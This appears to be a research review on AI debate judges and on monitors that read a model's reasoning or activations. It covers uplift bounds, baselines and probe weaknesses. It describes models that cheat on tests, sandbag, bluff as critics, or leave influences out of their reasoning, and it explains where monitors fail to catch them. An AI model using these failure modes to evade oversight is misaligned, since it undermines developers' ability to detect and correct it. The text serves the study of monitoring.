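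This judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers then restricted the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. With the restricted judge, adding a critic helped, and letting the model reply to the critic helped more. Early experiments with the ordinary judge had found no benefit from the reply. This fits the theory that a judge gains more from further argument when it can do less alone. It would be useful to know how many problems the restricted judge could still solve, because the two-thirds figure is for the ordinary one.

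The results also qualify the finding that rebuttals add nothing. Elasky and colleagues measured verdicts on fixed models, whereas a rebuttal used during training also affects what the models learn. But better verdicts didn't always come from better arguments. Critics facing the restricted judge often bluffed, and the judge was easy to sway. The researchers had to limit the length of critiques even with the ordinary judge, because critics otherwise learned to win by writing long ones. The limit also left less room to explain a subtle error.

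The rule for deciding the winner may also have made the judge rely more on its own ability. The judge had to say whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues point out that a judge who accepts a critic's objection may therefore have to solve the problem anyway. Judging the disputed step instead would be easier, but the reward would no longer depend directly on getting the right answer.

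## Monitors that read a model's reasoning or activations

Monitors usually decide whether a target has done something it shouldn't, such as cheating on a test, rather than whether an answer is right, as debate judges do. A monitor can also reach its verdict by analyzing the target's task itself instead of relying on the target's reasoning. For example, a monitor that reads a coding agent's chain of thought may predict cheating because the agent wrote down its plan, or because the monitor noticed that nobody could complete the task honestly.

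### What the monitor sees

Anwar and colleagues distinguish monitors by their inputs. A prompt-only monitor receives only the task prompt. An action monitor receives the prompt and the target's final action or answer. A reasoning monitor receives the prompt and the chain of thought, but not the action. Developers can also give a monitor all of these inputs.

Suppose a coding agent writes 100 programs, of which 60 are honest and 40 cheat on their tests. Monitors with different inputs label each program:

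| The monitor sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it always answers "honest") | 60% |
| Prompt | 70% |
| Prompt and reasoning | 88% |
| Prompt and program | 90% |
| Prompt, program and reasoning | 93% |

The gain attributed to the reasoning is 28, 18 or 3 points, depending on the baseline. The 28 points include what the monitor could infer from the prompt, such as that an impossible time limit makes cheating likely. The right figure is 18 for a developer who wants to stop the agent before it acts, when there is no program to inspect. For someone who reviews finished programs, it is 3, because the monitor could have found most of the cheating by analysing the code.

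In the model that Anwar and colleagues use, the monitored property depends only on the prompt and the output. An ideal monitor that sees the output therefore gains nothing from the reasoning, and the 3 points come entirely from the real monitor's limitations. The reasoning can contain more usable information than the program, for example when the program is long and confusing but the reasoning explains in one sentence what it does.

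An ideal action monitor is never less accurate than an ideal reasoning monitor. The gap in accuracy is large only if the reasoning leaves several outputs possible and the property being checked depends on which one the target produces. For example, the reasoning may describe a correct algorithm but leave open a detail that determines whether the program crashes.

Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not apply when the property being monitored concerns the target's computation, or the target itself, rather than its output. For example, a wrong answer looks the same whether the target made a mistake or failed on purpose, so even an ideal action monitor might not be able to tell which happened.

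### How much the reasoning can add

Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and Y the monitored property. The conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X) is the average amount by which the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the property for an ideal monitor that already has the prompt. Anwar and colleagues proved that

0 ≤ uplift ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

The information is in nats, which use natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The proof of the upper limit has four steps:

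1. An ideal monitor picks the most probable label, so its accuracy on each case is that label's probability.
2. Reading the reasoning changes the labels' probabilities. The highest probability can't rise by more than the total of all the changes, ignoring their signs.
3. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, this total is at most √(2D), where D measures in nats how far the probabilities have moved.
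4. The average of D over all prompts and reasoning is the conditional mutual information. An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so the limit on the average uplift follows.

With 0.02 nats of information, the uplift is at most √0.04, or 20 percentage points. If an ideal monitor is right 70% of the time with the prompt alone, the reasoning can't raise its accuracy above 90%.

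The true limit is half this bound. Probabilities add up to 1, so one label can gain only what the others lose, which is half the total in step 2. The limit is therefore √(I/2), or 10 percentage points for 0.02 nats of information. For example, suppose the prompt leaves a 50% chance of cheating, and the reasoning moves it to 60% or 40% equally often. The reasoning then provides about 0.02 nats, and accuracy rises from 50% to 60%.

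The same paper also gives the minimum information a monitor needs from the reasoning to reach a target accuracy. If a yes-or-no property is equally likely to be true or false given the prompt alone, the reasoning must provide at least 0.119 bits (0.082 nats) about it for 70% accuracy, 0.531 bits for 90%, and 0.919 bits for 99%. A monitor therefore can't be very reliable if the reasoning only hints at misbehaviour.

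Reasoning must be informative about the output to give any uplift, but that isn't sufficient. With O for the output,

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The first term on the right is information about the monitored property, and the second is information about the rest of the output. Reasoning that reveals which sorting method a program will use, but not whether it will cheat, contributes only to the second term. The reasoning a target needs to solve a task may therefore not help the monitor.

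Even information about the property may not raise accuracy. Suppose 10% of outputs involve cheating, and reading the reasoning moves the monitor's estimate of that probability to 0% or 20%, equally often. An ideal monitor still answers "honest" every time, so the uplift in accuracy is zero. Yet the reasoning provides 0.075 nats, for which the original bound would allow an uplift of 39 points. If the prompts don't help distinguish the cases, the reasoning still raises the AUC from 0.5 to 0.78, because the monitor can give half the honest outputs a lower suspicion score than any of the cheating ones. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of uplift when misbehaviour is rare.

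### Why real monitors fall short

A real monitor has to use the target's reasoning to predict what the target will do, then recognise whether that is misbehaviour. Anwar and colleagues call the error in the first step the information gap and the error in the second the elicitation error. Suppose a coding agent writes that it will "use the usual trick". A monitor that has no information about the trick can't predict the program the agent will write, which is an information gap. If the monitor can predict the exact program but doesn't recognise it as cheating, it makes an elicitation error.

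With both errors in nats, the monitor's accuracy is below the ideal by at most

√(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

Errors of 0.01 nats each could therefore cause a loss of up to 20 points. Using a copy of the target as the monitor removes the information gap, because the copy makes the same predictions about what follows from the reasoning. It doesn't remove the elicitation error, which Anwar and colleagues expect to be the larger problem with current models.

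The uplift bound applies only to ideal monitors, and an ideal prompt-only monitor has full information about how the target responds to every prompt. If the target always cheats on some tasks and never on others, this monitor is always right, so reading the reasoning gives zero uplift. A real monitor lacks this information, so the reasoning might improve its accuracy a great deal. Measured uplift can therefore exceed the theoretical limit, and researchers need to run the prompt-only baseline with the monitor they actually use.

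Even the simplest baseline can change how a result looks. Anwar and colleagues trained models on three tasks where a cheat could earn the same reward as a proper solution, with an extra reward for satisfying a reasoning monitor. In some runs they added a reward for reasoning that made the model's output more predictable. The last column below is 100% minus the cheating rate, which is roughly what a monitor would score by calling everything honest:

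| Task | Predictability reward | Outputs that cheat | Monitor's accuracy | Always "honest" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | No | 72.0% | 28.5% | 28.0% |
| Programming | Yes | 11.9% | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| Mathematics | No | 96.9% | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| Mathematics | Yes | 1.3% | 94.3% | 98.7% |
| Formal mathematical statements | No | 98.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Formal mathematical statements | Yes | 25.8% | 51.2% | 74.2% |

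The researchers present the higher accuracy as evidence that the added reward keeps reasoning monitorable. But a monitor that ignored the reasoning and always answered "honest" would have shown a similar or larger rise on every task. The added reward greatly reduced cheating, which is valuable, but these accuracies don't show that the monitor would catch the cheating that remains. Reporting separately how often the monitor caught cheating and how often it cleared honest work would be more informative.

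### Monitors that fill in missing steps

A capable monitor can also make incomplete reasoning look complete. If a target writes only "32u + 4 = 3044, so u = 95", the monitor can do the subtraction and division itself. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues had a monitor predict whether a target would solve equations like this one. One version of the instructions told the monitor to accept reasoning that seemed incomplete, which makes its verdict depend more on its own arithmetic.

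In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) tried to penalise missing steps. They had a language model rate reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. Legibility is whether the user could read and follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains every significant step the user would need to reach the answer.

The rater's instructions include worked examples. For a right-angled triangle with short sides of 3 and 4, the reasoning "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 2 out of 4 for coverage. Reasoning that writes out all the arithmetic but doesn't mention Pythagoras's theorem gets 3. Any good rater could fill in the missing steps, so the examples should discourage it from crediting the target with them.

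The rater receives the task, the reasoning and the target's answer. The researchers include only cases where that answer was right, so the rater in effect has the correct answer and doesn't have to solve the problem to know where the reasoning should lead. This also means that a target's wrong answers can't lower its score. But the rater can still fill gaps in the reasoning itself, and knowing the answer may make that easier.

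To check for this, the researchers deleted paragraphs, an important step, or all of the reasoning, and coverage fell. Removing all the reasoning is close to a checker-alone baseline, because the rater still has the task and the answer. The tests show that the rater detects large omissions, but it could still miss the omission of small steps that are obvious to it.

On difficult questions, five models scored 95.3% to 99.4% of the maximum for coverage and 97.3% to 99.9% for legibility. A second rater gave similar scores, but both raters were Gemini 2.5 models and might skip the same steps. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the rater's ability determines which steps a target can leave out without losing marks. A much weaker rater would better test whether people could follow the reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a related standard, that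 weaker models should be able to follow a stronger model's reasoning.

Coverage is also better evidence than accuracy about the predictability reward, because a rater can't raise it by always answering "honest". Adding that reward raised coverage from 1.67 to 2.60 out of 4 on the programming task and from 0.97 to 2.47 on formal statements, while legibility stayed close to 4. But reasoning can be complete without making misbehaviour detectable, so these scores don't replace a test of detection.

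### OpenAI's evaluations

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests that other researchers now use. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes six of them, in which a monitor reads the reasoning and some information about the task but not the target's final answer. Withholding the answer prevents the monitor from detecting a property by inspecting the output, but the monitor could still predict the property from the task, so a prompt-only baseline is still necessary.

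Intervention tests measure whether a monitor can detect an outside influence, such as a hint. Suppose a target model gives a particular answer 20% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with it. The hint must account for at least 60 of every 80 such answers given with the hint, or 75%. If the monitor reports the hint's influence in 45% of those 80 answers, its sensitivity is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6. The maximum score is 1, and the calculation doesn't require identifying which individual answers the hint caused.

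A monitor that always reported an influence would have perfect sensitivity. OpenAI therefore also measures specificity, the share of negative cases that the monitor correctly clears, and takes the square root of sensitivity times specificity. That monitor would then score zero. But Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that if the negative cases are responses to prompts without the hint, a monitor can do well just by checking whether the reasoning repeats the hint.

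Process tests use problems with a few known solution paths, and the monitor checks the reasoning for the necessary steps. *The First Few Tokens Matter* reports only sensitivity for these tests, so a monitor that always answered "yes" would score perfectly. A monitor that has the solutions could also infer from a right answer that the target took one of the known paths. Deleting the steps from the reasoning and rerunning the monitor would show how often it reports steps that aren't there.

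Outcome tests measure whether the reasoning reveals a property of the final output, such as whether the target cheats. They are closest to the practical purpose of monitoring, but they need examples of the property. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the model DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one public dataset for outcome tests, so there was nothing to detect.

DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable overall as the corresponding Gemma model, even though its reasoning was shorter. Longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so DiffusionGemma's shorter reasoning may have been more informative. The monitor could also have inferred more on its own. For each model, scoring the monitor when it sees only the prompt would help to tell these explanations apart.

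Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, gave target models the correct answer, presented as the user's guess, and measured whether their reasoning mentioned relying on it. Solving the question doesn't show a monitor here whether the target used the guess or worked out the answer. If the guess were wrong, a monitor that solved the question could become suspicious when the target's reasoning reached the same wrong answer.

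The same paper cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially less monitorable than that of the company's earlier models. If targets write down less of their reasoning, a monitor's own ability will probably account for more of its score. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers publish detection rates, uplift and two measures of the reasoning's quality. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

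### Influences that necessary reasoning leaves out

One argument for reasoning monitors is that a target can't hide reasoning it needs to write down. Bürger and colleagues tested the stronger claim that reasoning is monitorable whenever the target needs it to reach its answer. They counted reasoning as necessary if the target had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without it.

In one task, the researchers had a model diagnose one of ten thyroid conditions from up to 22 facts about a patient. They removed one fact at a time and sampled up to 2,000 responses with and without it. They used half the samples to find facts that made the correct diagnosis more likely and the other half to measure the effect, because using the same samples for both would bias the score.

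They then had another language model judge whether the reasoning left the fact out, merely mentioned it, or used it. Only using the fact counted as revealing its influence, because targets often copy out the whole patient record before reasoning. The final score is the share of correct responses that reveal the influence, divided by the minimum share that the fact must have influenced.

With Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct responses with necessary reasoning, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never revealed either influence, so both scores were close to zero.

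The researchers also tested whether these facts affected the answer only after the reasoning was complete. They took reasoning written without the fact, kept its stored activations unchanged, restored the fact to the prompt, and had the target model answer. This reproduced only about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore seems to have worked through the reasoning without appearing in its text.

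These low scores are unlikely to come from a judge filling in missing steps. A judge with medical knowledge might assume that sex had influenced a thyroid diagnosis, but that assumption would raise the score. The judge also agreed with human labels 93% to 95% of the time on 498 examples, and on all further samples from the low-scoring cases.

High scores would be harder to interpret. The method can't identify responses that a fact did not influence, so it can't measure specificity. A target would score perfectly if it claimed to use every fact or if the judge always found an influence. A monitor might also correctly predict the influence of sex without reading any reasoning, by using the fact that doctors interpret some thyroid tests differently for men and women. Its verdict would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether the target's reasoning is monitorable.

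### Probes that depend on the text

Activations might reveal what the reasoning leaves out, which is one reason to use probes as monitors. But probes can also succeed by detecting evidence already in the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 ICML study, tested probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly).

When the researchers removed tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts that asked for it or reasoning that mentioned it, the probes' AUC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Researchers normally remove such evidence when they test monitors that read outputs. Comparing those monitors with a probe tested with that evidence left in therefore exaggerates the advantage of reading activations.

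The team also trained models to show two of the behaviours without mentioning them:

| Behaviour | AUC with textual evidence | AUC on models that don't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |

The sandbagging probe did barely better than chance on these models. This is a serious weakness, because a developer most needs a probe when the text reveals nothing. The activations may still have contained signs of sandbagging that the probe missed, since the extra training may have changed how the models represent it. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe could still detect lies that the text didn't reveal.

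Removing tokens may not remove all of their influence, because activations at later tokens contain information about earlier ones. This also makes text inversion possible. A probe could therefore use information from a deleted instruction that is unavailable to a monitor reading only the remaining text.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop. Its probes for malicious requests had an AUC of 1.0, which fell below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. A probe with no useful evidence would score about 0.5. These probes almost always ranked malicious requests as less suspicious than harmless ones, so removing the words seems to have reversed the cues they relied on. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found a similar weakness in probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test. Those probes mostly responded to the structured format of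 standard test questions and failed on freely written prompts.

High selectivity wouldn't rule out this problem. A better control is a classifier trained on the same labelled examples but given only the text.

### Comparisons with text classifiers and prompted monitors

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared such a classifier with several kinds of probe and with GPT-5.2 as a monitor on nine tasks. The classifier uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to those that are rare in other texts. GPT-5.2 was given either instructions alone or instructions and a few examples. A probe or the word-counting classifier did best on six of the nine tasks.

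In one task, the monitor had to predict whether Qwen3-32B would finish its reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The researchers labeled each point by generating 50 continuations from it, and kept only the points where at least 45 agreed. They trained the classifiers on varied non-mathematical questions and tested them on mathematical puzzles.

Longer reasoning is more likely to be near its end, so a probe could succeed by estimating length. Some puzzles might also produce more positive cases than others. To control for both, the researchers balanced positive and negative test cases within each 500-token length range and within each puzzle.

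The probes all had AUCs above 0.90, and the word-counting classifier also clearly beat GPT-5.2. Some GPT-5.2 monitors answered "yes" in at least 93% of cases, although only half of the cases were positive. This greatly lowered their scores on the main measure, which multiplies the share of positive cases caught by the share of negative cases cleared. Random guessing scores 0.25, and always answering "yes" scores zero.

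The word-counting classifier read the same text as GPT-5.2 and did much better, so GPT-5.2's failure doesn't show that the text lacked the necessary information. The classifier had learned from many labelled examples, while GPT-5.2 had at most a handful. When a probe beats a prompted monitor, the reason may therefore be its training rather than its access to activations.

The prompted monitors were competitive or better on several of the other tasks, so researchers need both kinds of baseline. A text classifier controls for what a probe could learn from labels, and a language model for what general knowledge could supply. Researchers can use conditional probing to measure what activations add to the text and both baselines' scores.
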